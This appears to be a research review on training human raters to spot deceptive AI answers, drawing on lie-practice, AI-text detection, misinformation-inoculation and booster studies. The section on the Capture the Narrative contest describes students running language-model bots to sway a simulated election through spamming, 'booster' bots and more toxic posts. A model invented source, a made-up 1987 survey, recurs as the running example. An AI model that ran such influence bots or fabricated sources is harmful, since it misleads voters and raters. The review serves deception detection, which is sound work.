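Practice makes lying easier. In *Learning to lie* (2012), 42 Belgian students answered yes-or-no questions about what they had done that day, such as whether they had drunk water. They lied or told the truth depending on the colour of the answer labels. During training, one group lied on 75% of trials, another on 50% and a third on 25%. The researchers compared how long students took to lie and to tell the truth, both on the questions used to vary the amount of lying and on questions where everyone lied half the time.

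Before training, the students who would go on to lie most took 222 milliseconds longer to lie than to tell the truth on the second kind of question. This delay fell to 53 milliseconds during training but rose back to 180 afterwards. On the questions where they had practised lying every time, the delay fell from 111 milliseconds before training to 24 afterwards. Lying therefore stayed easier only for the lies they had practised. If practising one lie doesn't make another easier, there is less reason to expect it to help people detect other people's lies.

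People may improve more at lying if they try to. *A Repeated Lie Becomes a Truth?* describes an experiment in which participants practised lying to get faster at it. Afterwards, they took no longer to lie than to tell the truth, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. Another group had no training but were told that lying usually takes longer and that they should try to speed up. They also got faster, but still took longer to lie than to tell the truth. The samples were small.

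Preparation may also make lies more convincing. *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* summarises evidence that judges are worse at detecting lies when the liar knew beforehand that they would have to lie. However, the two training experiments measured only speed and errors in people's own answers.

### Written answers from AI models

Wright and colleagues linked only one cue, hesitation, to both lying and detecting lies, and written answers don't show it. A person who learns to lie without pausing may become more aware of other people's pauses, but that won't help them judge text. The lack of a face may matter less, since *Accuracy of deception judgments*, another meta-analysis, found that people judge lies more accurately when they can hear them than when they can only see them.

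Raters could still look for signs of deception in the wording. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer found in *I Told You So!* that people with more accurate beliefs about such signs were better at recognising truths but no better at recognising lies. Raters with accurate beliefs might likewise raise fewer false alarms but catch no more deceptions.

The lack of a live exchange is another reason to doubt that the link between lying and detecting lies would carry over to AI outputs. Before the Deceptive Interaction Task, two studies without social interaction found no significant relationship between the two skills, though one came close. Wright and colleagues suggest that the shared skill may work best when people can interact. A rater who reads a finished answer can't interact with the model. Someone who questions a chatbot can, but participants in the task mostly listened to short speeches and gave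 a verdict, so their results provide little evidence about skill at questioning.

The task also involved opinions, which listeners could not check. To catch the invented survey in the canal answer, a rater has to look it up or know the subject, and skill at lying does not replace either. That skill is more likely to help when a rater has to judge motive, such as whether a model left out a fact on purpose. But the participants were judging people much like themselves. They felt more guilt, anxiety and mental effort when lying than when telling the truth, and could expect the same of others. A rater has no similar basis for guessing how a model's deceptive answers will differ from its honest ones.

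## Building deceptive bots with language models

Raters who want to know what a model's deceptions look like could have a model write some. Students did this on a large scale in Capture the Narrative, a contest to sway a simulated election with language-model bots. Afterwards, they were no more confident than before that they could spot bots, and nobody tested whether they had become better at it. Some people who often write with language models are very good at recognising AI-written text, but this skill may not help raters much, because they usually know that an AI wrote the answer they are judging.

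### How the contest worked

Vassar, Masood and Pearce (2026) describe the first contest in *On Capturing the Narrative*. They ran it from the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in 2025. For four weeks, 108 teams from 18 Australian universities competed on Legit Social, a social network built for the contest. The fictional Republic of Kingston was electing a president, and the organisers assigned half the teams to each of the two main candidates.

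The voters were 4,000 AI citizens, each with a profile of 40 characteristics, such as age, job and political leaning. The citizens read posts, reacted to them and wrote their own. After each interaction, a partly random rule determined whether their opinions changed. Seven other AI characters played the candidates, the outgoing president, and journalists and columnists who wrote about events on the network.

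Each team could run one account by hand and up to 40 bots. The bots could do most things an ordinary user could, except vote. Together, the teams' bots produced 7,068,206 posts, about 60% of all content on the platform.

### Why teams chose volume over subtlety

Teams earned a story score and an engagement score. The story score rose when a citizen changed its opinion on a political issue or its choice of candidate, and changes close to election day counted more. Teams also gained story points when their candidate led the weekly poll or the AI journalists quoted their posts. The engagement score counted likes and reposts, with extra points for posts that reached the homepage.

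The engagement score was meant to imitate the incentives of real social media, and it did so closely enough to encourage spamming. Of the 44 students who described their strategy afterwards, seven said they had switched to spamming. Some had planned "cohesive and subtle influence" but found that the platform rewarded quantity. Vassar and colleagues conclude that most teams put volume first. Seven students are weak evidence for that, but the number of posts supports it. The average team produced about 65,000 posts, equivalent to 58 a day from each of 40 bots.

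According to UNSW's *Queensland team wins Capture the Narrative event* (2025), points for engagement decided which four teams reached the final. In an article republished by the news site Bizz Buzz, the organisers quote one finalist as saying, "We needed to get a bit more toxic to get engagement."

Even the story score may have encouraged teams to post a lot. When a citizen changed its mind, every team whose posts it had read since its last update got credit, whether or not those posts had persuaded it. A team could therefore gain credit by showing many posts to many citizens.

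The teams also learned what worked on simulated voters. A post that swayed an AI citizen, or that the trending algorithm promoted, might not have fooled a person. An exercise for raters would have the same weakness if it scored their deceptions by whether they fooled another model.

### Whether students got better at spotting bots

UNSW promoted the contest in *Inside the cyber competition that trains students to detect – and defeat – AI misinformation* (2025), but the survey results don't support the claim that it trains students to detect misinformation. Students' confidence that they could detect bots did not change significantly, and the median answer was neutral both before and after. Their views on how common, influential and worrying bots are did not change significantly either, although they reported less guilt about spreading misinformation.

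In the second survey, students also reported whether they could tell rival teams' bots from the simulated citizens. Of the 69 who answered, 40% thought they could, 32% were neutral and 27% said they had difficulty. Vassar and colleagues later write that 59% were "unable to distinguish" the two, but that figure includes the neutral answers.

None of this measures detection. A student who got better at spotting bots but also saw how convincing they can be might have reported the same confidence as before. In Bad Vaxx, too, confidence was a poor guide to improvement. The organisers knew which accounts were bots, so they could have tested students on a sample of accounts and calculated hit rates and false-alarm rates.

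The survey is weak evidence even about confidence. It had no control group, and only 83 students answered the second questionnaire, down from 256 for the first. With at most 83 matched pairs, the comparison had about an 80% chance of detecting an average change of 0.3 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. The students who dropped out were about as technically skilled as those who stayed, but they may have been less interested in the subject. Most participants had a technical background, so the results may not apply to raters without one.

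Vassar and colleagues point out that students learned to manipulate a debate but were not trained to detect manipulation by others. They plan to add a defensive phase, known in cybersecurity as blue-teaming, that would also reward students for identifying and neutralising rival bots in real time. They also suggest giving less credit for each additional post and more for lasting changes in opinion.

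Practice at detection could then explain any improvement, so the organisers would need some teams that only defend to test whether building bots improves detection further.

### What people practise when a model does the writing

A model can invent a falsehood, word it, or both. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a text's ideas, which are what its author decided to say, from its prose, which is the words used to say it. A rater who tells a model to add a nonexistent 1987 survey to the canal answer supplies the idea and leaves the prose to the model. If the rater asks only for a subtly false answer about canals, the model supplies both, and the rater practises only prompting and selecting.

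Students in Capture the Narrative seem to have spent little of their effort on the falsehoods themselves. Only four of the 44 strategy descriptions dealt with personas and fake narratives. Nine dealt with automation, eight with dividing bots into roles (such as "boosters" that amplified other bots' posts), and eight with copying popular content. Students also could not have looked closely at most of what their bots wrote, because reading an average team's output at ten seconds a post would take about 180 hours.

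Having a model do the writing should weaken any benefit from the generation effect. The closest evidence is about judging news rather than writing it. MIT News describes a study in which an AI chatbot helped people identify fake news. By the fourth week, they performed 15 percentage points worse without the chatbot than they had before the study, yet about a quarter of them felt they were improving.

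Prompting and selecting could still teach raters something that writing by hand can't. A rater who asks a model for ten false versions of the canal answer sees how that model makes up a source. To choose the most convincing version, the rater also has to work out why the others are less convincing. This would be better preparation for judging models if a model deceives in much the same way whether or not it is following instructions. Capture the Narrative can't show whether the gain outweighs the loss, because no team wrote all its posts by hand.

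### People who often write with language models

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found that working with language models may teach people to recognise AI writing. They paid freelancers to judge whether a person or an AI had written each of 300 nonfiction articles. Half came from American publications such as *Scientific American*, and language models wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles.

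The articles came in five batches of 60. GPT-4o wrote the AI articles in the first batch, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote those in the second. For the third, GPT-4o wrote the AI articles and then paraphrased them to avoid detection. OpenAI's o1-Pro wrote those in the fourth and fifth. For the fifth, it was given instructions for sounding human, which were based on a list of the clues the freelancers looked for. The freelancers explained every judgement but never learned which were right.

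Four people judged the first batch. None of them used language models for writing, though one used them every day for other purposes. They flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI-written, so they were close to guessing. The table shows the results for five people who often wrote or edited with language models.

| | AI articles flagged (of 150) | Human articles wrongly flagged (of 150) | o1-Pro articles flagged (of 60) |
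|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 145 | 10 | 56 |
| Annotator 2 | 132 | 18 | 53 |
| Annotator 3 | 89 | 3 | 5 |
| Annotator 4 | 146 | 9 | 60 |
| Annotator 5 | 140 | 2 | 56 |
| Majority vote | 149 | 0 | 59 |

Their explanations mentioned vocabulary most often (53%), especially words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament". Sentence structure came next (36%), followed by grammar (25%), originality (24%) and quotations (22%). The inexperienced group took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. They also expected people to write more correctly than models, when the reverse was true.

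The majority vote did so well partly because the five annotators noticed different things. One paid attention to how natural the quotations sounded, another to how the article flowed. Annotator 3 took slang and contractions as signs of a human author, which worked until o1-Pro began using them. The other four annotators' votes corrected the resulting mistakes in all but one case.

### Whether frequent use causes the skill

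Russell and colleagues did not randomly assign anyone to write with language models. Most of the five worked as editors, proofreaders or writers, and people who read closely for a living might be good at this task anyway.

The researchers also chose them for their ability. After one frequent user did very well on the first batch, the researchers recruited ten more people with similar experience and gave them five of the hardest articles. Five of the ten passed, and four of those then scored at least 90% on the full batch. This selection inflates the group's results on that batch, but the other 240 articles were a fair test of the people selected. The study shows that some frequent users are excellent detectors, but not that most are.

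A larger study, *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), found that people who used language models more often were not significantly better at telling human text from AI text. It showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short texts, one written by a person and one by GPT-4o, and asked them to pick out the human text. The estimate is imprecise, however. Among people who received no feedback, the results are still compatible with daily users having about twice the odds of a correct answer compared with people who never used AI.

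The studies differ in other ways that could explain the disagreement. Milička and colleagues asked how often people used language models, not whether they wrote with them. Their texts were also only about 100 words long, which gives even skilled readers few clues, while the AI articles in the American study averaged more than 600 words in every batch.

The Czech participants did better when they were told after each pair whether they were right. Those randomly assigned to receive this feedback were correct 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the rest. Without feedback, people were less accurate the more confident they were. These results suggest that people need to learn which of their assumptions about AI text are wrong, and that seeing a lot of it is not enough. An editor who works on AI drafts gets similar feedback because they know where each draft came from.

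Frequent users of generative AI may also fail to use their skill at spotting AI-written text unless someone asks them to. PsyPost covers an experiment in which people read personal messages without being told who or what had written them. Heavy users of generative AI were no more likely than others to suspect that AI had written the messages.

### Newer models and the rater's task

These experiments used models from 2024, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the American study with 2026 models. There were early signs that detection was getting harder. *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* reports a Japanese survey of 403 people in which 59% judged a text by OpenAI's o1 to be human, compared with 44% for one by GPT-4o and 45% for one by a person. The survey used only one text from each source, so the particular texts may explain the difference.

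Software has kept up with AI writing better than people have. Desai and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written texts. So a developer that wants to know whether an AI wrote something has little need to train people to recognise AI writing.

The larger problem for raters is that recognising AI authorship is different from recognising a falsehood, and Russell and colleagues did not study factual accuracy. If a model wrote every answer in a rater's queue, words like "crucial" would appear in honest and deceptive answers alike. A rater who relied on those words would flag both kinds of answer at about the same rate, so d′ would be about zero.

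A few of the experts' clues are closer to what a rater needs. The models had to include quotations from relevant experts but had little more than a title and subtitle to work from, so they probably made up many of the quotations. The freelancers noticed that the people quoted all sounded alike. One also noticed that the same names kept appearing, and 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude articles included an Emily or a Sarah. Someone who has often seen a model fill gaps with stock names and interchangeable experts might be quicker to doubt the canal answer's 1987 survey. But such knowledge can go out of date quickly, since o1-Pro tended to use real people's names instead.

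## Learning to detect deception without producing it

A production exercise takes up raters' time, so it is worthwhile only if it teaches them more than simpler training would. Simpler options include briefing raters on deceivers' tactics, or having them judge examples and then showing them the right answers. The evidence is better for practice with answers, which made people modestly better at telling true headlines from false ones across three experiments. The results for briefings are less certain. Researchers have hardly compared either option with writing deceptions, apart from the Indian headline experiment, in which writing had no clear advantage over reading about tactics.

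### A briefing drawn from fact-checked claims

In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) based their briefing on 214,646 claims that 236 organisations had fact-checked in 51 languages. GPT-4o listed up to five persuasion tactics in each claim, which produced about 28,000 different labels. Two researchers merged these into 48 strategies in 13 groups. Appeals to authority and to emotion were the most common, each appearing in about 65% of claims. In all 15 of the most common languages, conspiracy theories tended to occur with fabricated information and appeals to fear.

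In July 2026, the researchers tested the briefing on 749 American adults, randomly assigned to five groups. One received the full briefing, which described the 13 groups of strategies, how common each one is and which tend to occur together. It also included three practice claims with feedback and a reminder that a persuasive tactic does not make a claim false. The other four groups received the briefing without the reminder, the reminder alone, a prompt to consider accuracy, or nothing.

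Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how believable 20 claims about news events were. GPT-4o had written the 13 false claims, so the test is closer to a rater's work than most experiments with headlines are. The researchers had compiled the seven true ones from news outlets and official sources.

| | True claims | False claims | Discernment | AUC | Median minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.08 | 3.03 | 2.05 | 0.76 | 26.1 |
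| Reminder alone | 5.08 | 3.12 | 1.96 | 0.76 | 28.2 |
| Accuracy prompt | 5.09 | 2.92 | 2.17 | 0.78 | 25.8 |
| Briefing without reminder | 5.09 | 2.94 | 2.15 | 0.79 | 29.7 |
| Full briefing | 5.08 | 2.80 | 2.28 | 0.80 | 32.8 |

The full briefing raised the discernment score by 0.23 points, or 0.15 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 0.58 points, so the briefing may have had a useful effect or none. The rise in AUC was barely significant (p = 0.047), and Guo and colleagues call it "not robust". The p-value was 0.20 before they excluded three people who had entered through a leaked link.

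The briefing lowered belief in false claims without making people suspicious of everything, since belief in true claims was almost identical in all five groups. More people dropped out of the two groups that learned about strategies (15%, compared with 8% in the other groups), so those who finished may have been unusually motivated. According to the researchers' calculations, dropout alone could not have reversed the direction of the result.

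Discernment improved most clearly for claims on unfamiliar topics, rising by 0.42 points (margin of error 0.03 to 0.80), compared with only 0.04 on familiar topics. This makes sense because people who know nothing about an event can judge a claim by little except its wording. Participants rated their familiarity after the briefing, so the briefing could have influenced their ratings, although average familiarity was similar in all the groups.

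This result is encouraging because raters often judge answers on subjects they don't know well. But a tactic that is common in false claims may be just as common in true ones. The canal answer's invented survey is an appeal to authority, and an honest answer about canals might cite a survey too. Fact-checkers had rated only 4.3% of the claims in the collection true, so the counts mostly describe doubtful claims rather than how they differ from true ones.

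### Why the briefing includes a reminder

A doctor's accurate warning about a dangerous drug appeals to both fear and authority. Reminding people that a claim's truth doesn't depend on how it tries to persuade them may keep them from growing suspicious of honest claims, as Bad News players may.

Guo and colleagues also gave the briefings to two AI models, which rated claims while role-playing American survey respondents. The reminder strongly affected one of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows its ratings when it reported having no factual basis for judging the false claims.

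| | True claims | False claims | Discernment | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.26 | 4.38 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Briefing without reminder | 4.82 | 4.38 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Full briefing | 5.40 | 3.44 | 1.96 | 0.81 |

Without the reminder, the model trusted true claims less and false claims just as much as before, so the briefing made its judgements worse. With the reminder, its judgements became much better. The models' version of the reminder also told them to assess plausibility separately from style, and to reserve scepticism for claims that were both implausible and full of tactics. Some of the improvement may have come from these instructions.

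The briefing alone raised the AUC of the other model, GPT-4o-mini, from 0.68 to about 0.82. Adding the reminder left its AUC nearly unchanged, at 0.81, but raised its discernment score from 1.61 to 2.06.

For people, the two versions of the briefing did not differ significantly in discernment (0.12 points), and neither version reduced belief in true claims. The reminder therefore looks like an easy precaution for human raters rather than a proven part of the training.

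### Practice on labelled headlines

People can also learn a category from examples without being told the rules, which psychologists call inductive learning. Radiologists learn to recognise malignant tumours partly this way. Inductive learning might suit judging whether news is true, because people rarely seem to use explicit rules when they do so. In an earlier study of 327 Americans, participants distinguished true headlines from false ones at well above chance, but only 6% of the time reported using a rule they could describe.

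*An Inductive Learning Intervention to Improve News Veracity Discernment* (Modirrousta-Galian, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2026) describes that study and reports three new experiments. Participants first looked at 32 headlines labelled true or false, in runs of eight of the same kind. They then classified another 32 in mixed order, with feedback after each one. Along the way, they predicted how well they would do later and wrote down what the headlines of each kind had in common and how the two kinds differed. Finally, they and a control group rated new headlines without feedback.

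| | People | Control group's activity | AUC, control | AUC, trained | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 214 | None | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| Experiment 2 | 483 | Pac-Man | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| Experiment 3 | 438 | None | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.30 |

The pooled effect on AUC was a small but fairly secure gain of 0.24 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.12 to 0.35, although the effect in Experiment 2 alone was not significant. People also became more inclined to call headlines false, by 0.43 standard deviations. The researchers attribute this mostly to lower ratings of false headlines, which would indicate skill. In Experiment 3, however, ratings of true headlines also fell, by about 0.15 points on a six-point scale, compared with 0.44 for false ones, so the training may have added a little general suspicion.

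Seeing the answers appears to be essential. In a supplementary study, the researchers removed the labels and the feedback but kept almost everything else. People got no better at telling true headlines from false ones, and they rated both as less credible than before. That study had no control group, but it suggests that looking at many examples, or thinking hard about them, is not enough.

Practice has limits even when people see the answers. Thirty-one days after Experiment 2, the trained group had no advantage in judging headlines, and it was no better at telling real websites from fake ones. The training had worked poorly in that experiment, so there was little to retain. Practice also can't supply missing facts. The researchers point out that someone who knows nothing about vaccines can't learn from other headlines whether vaccines contain microchips.

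Similar training had effects of up to 1.82 standard deviations when people had to tell real faces from AI-generated ones, which differ in visible ways. Catching the invented canal survey is more like judging a headline than a face, so the smaller effects are probably a better guide to how much training would help raters. A developer would also need a set of AI answers that it already knew to be deceptive or honest.

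### Whether the order of difficulty matters

In Experiment 2, the researchers tried to strengthen the training by explaining why the skill matters and awarding badges for good scores, but the effect shrank. The headlines went from easy to hard, so people's accuracy fell over time, and their predictions showed that they had noticed. The researchers suspected that the badges had drawn attention to the decline and discouraged people.

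Experiment 3 therefore reversed the order of the classification practice so that scores would rise during training and the badges would reward progress. The effect doubled, but this does not establish that starting with hard examples works best.

The experiments don't establish this, because participants weren't randomly assigned to one order or the other. In Experiment 3, the "true" and "false" buttons also stayed in place, and the control group no longer played Pac-Man. Experiment 1 used the easy-to-hard order without badges and had nearly the same effect as Experiment 3 (0.29 and 0.30). Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues write that attributing the differences to particular features of the training "would be conjecture".

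Their other evidence for discouragement is also weak. When they left out the roughly one third of trained participants whose accuracy had fallen most, the effect in Experiment 2 rose from 0.15 to 0.28. But they left out nobody from the control group, so the effect may have risen only because they removed some of the weaker judges from the trained group.

### Practice compared with playing the deceiver

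Some of the same researchers had earlier compared practice directly with Bad News. In *Effects of Inductive Learning and Gamification on News Veracity Discernment*, Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke (2023) randomly assigned 282 people to four groups. One group played Bad News, one classified 42 headlines with feedback, one did the same task with badges and other game elements, and one had no training. Everyone then rated 36 new headlines.

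The four groups did not differ significantly, and a Bayesian analysis strongly favoured their being equally good. But with about 70 people in each group, a comparison between any two has a margin of error of about 0.33 standard deviations, so the experiment could easily have missed a benefit as small as the 0.24 that the later experiments found. The later training was also more thorough, with 64 headlines instead of 42 and a first stage in which people studied labelled examples. So there is better evidence that practice works, but no good evidence yet that it works better than playing a deceiver.

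### Adding feedback to misinformation games

The developers of Bad News have since added practice exercises with feedback to the game. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) tested this addition in six experiments, reported in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*.

In the first, 191 people played the game and then rated 12 social media posts. A randomly chosen half learned after each post whether they had been right and which manipulation technique, if any, the post used. A week later, everyone rated a different set of posts, which they had also seen before playing. The feedback group lowered their ratings of misinformation by 0.56 standard deviations more than the other group, and raised their ratings of real news by 1.03 more. Both groups had practised rating posts after the game, so the benefit came from the feedback rather than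 the practice alone.

The size of this effect is partly misleading, because people received praise only for extreme ratings. Someone who rated a fake post 3 out of 7 was on the correct side of the scale but got no praise. People may simply have learned to use the ends of the scale.

A second experiment, with just over 300 people, compared three kinds of feedback. The effects after a week, again relative to playing without feedback, were as follows.

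| Feedback | Misinformation | Real news |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | −0.35 | +0.47 |
| Right or wrong, plus the ideal rating (1 or 7) | −0.71 | +0.74 |
| Right or wrong, plus the manipulation technique | −0.21 | +0.41 |

Showing people the ideal rating produced the largest effects, but Leder and colleagues acknowledge that it encourages black-and-white thinking. Simple feedback still had a clear benefit. The exercise seems to have been less effective when people also had to name the technique, and its effect on ratings of misinformation was no longer clearly different from zero. The researchers suggest people may have concentrated on guessing the technique instead of judging the post. If so, raters might learn more from being told which answers were false than from sorting deceptions into types.

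The other four experiments used the public versions of Bad News and Harmony Square, a similar game in which the player stirs up trouble in a peaceful town. After playing, people judged four or five headlines and received feedback. When they wrongly called an honest headline misleading, Harmony Square warned them against being too sceptical, much like the reminder in the tactics briefing. Two of these experiments compared players with and without feedback. The table shows how both groups' ratings changed between the start and end of the game, on a seven-point scale.

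| | Misinformation | Real news | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony Square without feedback | −0.38 | −0.36 | +0.02 |
| Harmony Square with feedback | −0.19 | +0.77 | +0.96 |
| Bad News without feedback | −0.37 | −0.27 | +0.10 |
| Bad News with feedback | −0.26 | +0.20 | +0.46 |

Players trusted everything less without feedback, as critics of these games had found, but trusted real news more with it. AUC improved by 0.39 standard deviations for Harmony Square but only 0.06 for Bad News, so the discernment scores make the effect on Bad News players look larger than it was. The researchers collected the data with and without feedback in different weeks instead of assigning players at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

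The two randomised experiments show that feedback still helps after a week, but they don't show how much of the initial benefit remained by then or what happened later.

None of the six experiments tested feedback without a game, so they can't show whether the game adds anything to the feedback. Leder and colleagues argue that few people would volunteer for a plain exercise in rating headlines, but many choose to play a game. That appeal matters less for raters, because developers pay them to judge answers.

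### Whether people improve just by judging AI texts

Raters might need no training if they improved through experience alone. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports such a learning effect. In the study, 154 people made 918 judgements of news texts written by humans and several AI models. They used two sliders, one from human-written to machine-written and the other from legitimate to fake. Average scores on the first slider fell early in people's sessions and then levelled off, which the paper interprets as improvement at detecting AI text.

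The scores don't support that interpretation. A lower score means people thought a text was more likely to be human-written. Someone improving would score AI texts higher and human texts lower, and an average over both can't show whether that happened. The fall looks more like people becoming readier to call texts human-written. Across all the data, average ratings of human and AI texts did not differ significantly on either slider.

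So it is unclear whether people improved at all, through familiarity with the task or otherwise. Even the change in average scores may not reflect a change in anyone's judgements. People made only about six judgements each on average, and those who kept going may have been more trusting from the start.

Loth and colleagues also mention their larger analysis, in which people got worse at detecting fake news as they judged more texts, possibly from fatigue, while their ability to recognise AI authorship stayed about the same. This finding and the supplementary study of headlines give little reason to expect raters to improve without learning which of their judgements were wrong.

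### Warnings and games about deepfakes

Deepfakes are AI-generated videos or recordings that falsely show someone saying or doing something. *Immunizing the Public Against AI-Generated Disinformation* (Zhang, Kim and Scott, 2025) compared two ways of preparing people for political deepfakes. A third of the participants read warnings about the threat and the typical features of deepfakes, a third played a game in which they tried to identify deepfakes, and a third had no preparation. Everyone then saw a deepfake that either matched or contradicted their own views. In one, Joe Biden appeared to make a statement in favour of abortion rights.

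Inoculation made people more aware of deepfakes, more willing to debunk them and more likely to look for more information. In *'Inoculation' helps people spot political deepfakes, study finds* (2026), an article for The Conversation reprinted in The Conway Daily Sun, Zhang writes that the text and the game both make people better at spotting deepfakes.

The game counts as active inoculation, but its players judged deepfakes rather than making them. The experiment is therefore another comparison of a briefing with practice, and does not test the effect of producing deepfakes. At the end, participants saw a deepfake but no genuine video, so greater awareness could reflect general suspicion rather than an ability to tell fake from genuine videos.

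The content of a warning may matter more than whether people play a game. In *A Warning is Not Enough. Teach Me How to Spot Deepfakes*, Huang and Hu (2025) gave Americans a warning, practical tips for identifying deepfakes, or both, as text, an infographic or a video. The tips improved detection and made people more confident in their abilities. Such tips can go out of date, as clues to AI writing have.

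### Gains for the time spent

Some of the experiments allow a rough comparison of gains per minute of training. The table shows how far each trained group's AUC exceeded its control group's. The Bad News figure comes from the experiment by Basol and colleagues, minus the small improvement among Tetris players.

| Training | Extra minutes | Gain in AUC | Gain per 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics briefing without reminder | 3.6 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
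| Full tactics briefing | 6.7 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Labelled headlines, Experiment 1 | 14 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Labelled headlines, Experiment 2 | about 15 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Labelled headlines, Experiment 3 | 18 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Bad News | about 15 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The briefing looks most efficient, but its gain is among the least certain, and the experiments used different claims and headlines. Such rates can be misleading. For example, people who received the accuracy prompt had an AUC 0.02 higher than the control group and finished slightly sooner, but the prompt did not significantly improve their discernment. The feedback exercises in the games could be even more efficient, since they involved only four or five headlines, but their effects on AUC varied too much to give a useful rate.

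For a developer whose raters work for months, the total gain from training matters more than whether it takes ten minutes more or less. The full briefing and the labelled headlines produced about equal gains, and both took less than 20 minutes. The briefing's effect on AUC, inferred from its p-value, was about 0.23 standard deviations, compared with a pooled 0.24 for the headlines. An exercise as long as the 85-minute phishing session would need a considerably larger effect, or a longer-lasting one, to be worth the extra time.

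## How quickly the training wears off

Researchers measured most of the gains described so far within minutes of the training, but raters work for months. In studies that followed people for longer, much of the benefit was usually gone within two weeks unless people took a test right after training or repeated the training later. The effect of Bad News on ratings of misinformation shrank by about two thirds in nine days. Writing deceptions might make the lessons last longer than reading about them does, but the follow-up studies don't show this.

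### Text, a game and videos over a month

The main evidence is five preregistered experiments with 11,759 Americans, reported in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025). One experiment tested a text, one tested Bad News, and three tested short videos. After about 10 days, some participants also received a booster, which was either the same training again or a shorter version of it.

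The text experiment used the same kind of climate message and misleading petition as the test that van der Linden and Roozenbeek describe. People read the petition either on the day of the training or later, and estimated what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. On the day of the training, the petition lowered untrained people's estimates from 84% to 80%, while people who had read the training text raised theirs from 85% to 92%. People who got the booster read the same text again.

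In the game experiment, people played Bad News and then rated how reliable misleading posts were. Their booster was a five-minute version of the game in which they picked three techniques to review and used them in a new scenario. The videos lasted about 30 seconds and explained how emotional language can mislead. Viewers rated how manipulative ten posts were, and the researchers calculated a discernment score.

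The table shows the difference between trained and untrained people, in standard deviations. The video results come from the last of the three video experiments.

| Training | Same day | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Bad News | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | Not measured | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

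The game's effect after nine days narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.061). The fall from 0.78 is probably real, because the two margins of error don't overlap (0.54 to 1.02 on the day of the game, and −0.01 to 0.50 after nine days). By day 29, nearly half the participants had dropped out, leaving only about 110 in each group, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the text's 0.28, with or without the booster.

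Maertens and colleagues compare the decline to an exponential forgetting curve, in which an effect loses the same fraction of its strength in each equal period, so most of the loss comes early. The text lost 48% of its effect in eight days. At that rate, only 0.07 would have remained after 29 days, but the actual figure was four times as large. This suggests that forgetting slowed down and that a small part of the benefit may last much longer than the rest.

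These results don't establish that the effects of games wear off faster than those of texts, because the researchers scored each format differently. In the text experiment, participants had to give a number that the text had supplied, so they could do well by remembering one fact. Bad News players had to apply six techniques to posts on many subjects. According to the paper's abstract, game-based training appears to fade faster, but co-author Stephan Lewandowsky said in a University of Oxford announcement that the effects were "nearly the same for videos, games, and text-based material".

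### How a test can act as a booster

In one video experiment, the effect was no longer significant among people who took their only test about two weeks after watching. But in the experiment shown in the table, it was still 0.23 after 29 days, even among people who had no booster. Maertens and colleagues attribute the difference to testing, since everyone in the 29-day experiment had also rated posts straight after the video.

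In *Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test*, Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024) examined how quickly misinformation training wears off. In their first experiment, with 503 people, some participants rated social media posts immediately after a training video and others did not. Two days later, those who had taken the immediate test were 0.42 standard deviations better than the control group at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones, while those who had not were only 0.01 better. A second experiment, with 673 people and a training game, had very similar results, and the immediate test strengthened people's memory of the lessons. Taking a test requires people to recall and apply what they have learned, which makes it easier to remember later.

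Testing may also explain why the effect of Bad News once appeared to last much longer. *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* (2021) describes three earlier experiments by Maertens, Roozenbeek, Basol and van der Linden. In the first, people rated posts right after the game and three more times later, and the effect lasted for at least three months. In the second, people were tested right after the game and not again until two months later, when the effect was no longer significant.

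Another possible explanation is that people remembered their earlier ratings and repeated them. The third experiment addressed this by giving 87 players a different set of posts after a week. Their average rating of fake posts barely changed, from 2.83 to 2.79 out of 7, according to Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2020) in *Supplemental Materials for Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation*. This makes it less likely that people just repeated their ratings but doesn't rule it out, because the two sets of posts were not equally believable. Ratings of emotional posts rose by 0.74 points between the sets, while ratings of posts that impersonated someone fell by 0.59.

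Testing the same people repeatedly also trains them, so researchers who do this will tend to overestimate how long the effects of a single session last. The text and game experiments of 2025 avoided this by testing each trained participant only once after the training. Raters may retain the training better than those participants, because judging answers straight after an exercise provides much the same rehearsal as an immediate test, but only if the answers call for what the exercise taught.

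### Whether suspicion or skill fades

The 2025 game experiment counted only ratings of misleading posts. If players trust such posts more after nine days, they may have forgotten the techniques or just become less suspicious of everything.

The second of the earlier experiments offers a clue, because its participants also rated real news. The table shows their average reliability ratings on a seven-point scale.

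| | Before | Right after | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
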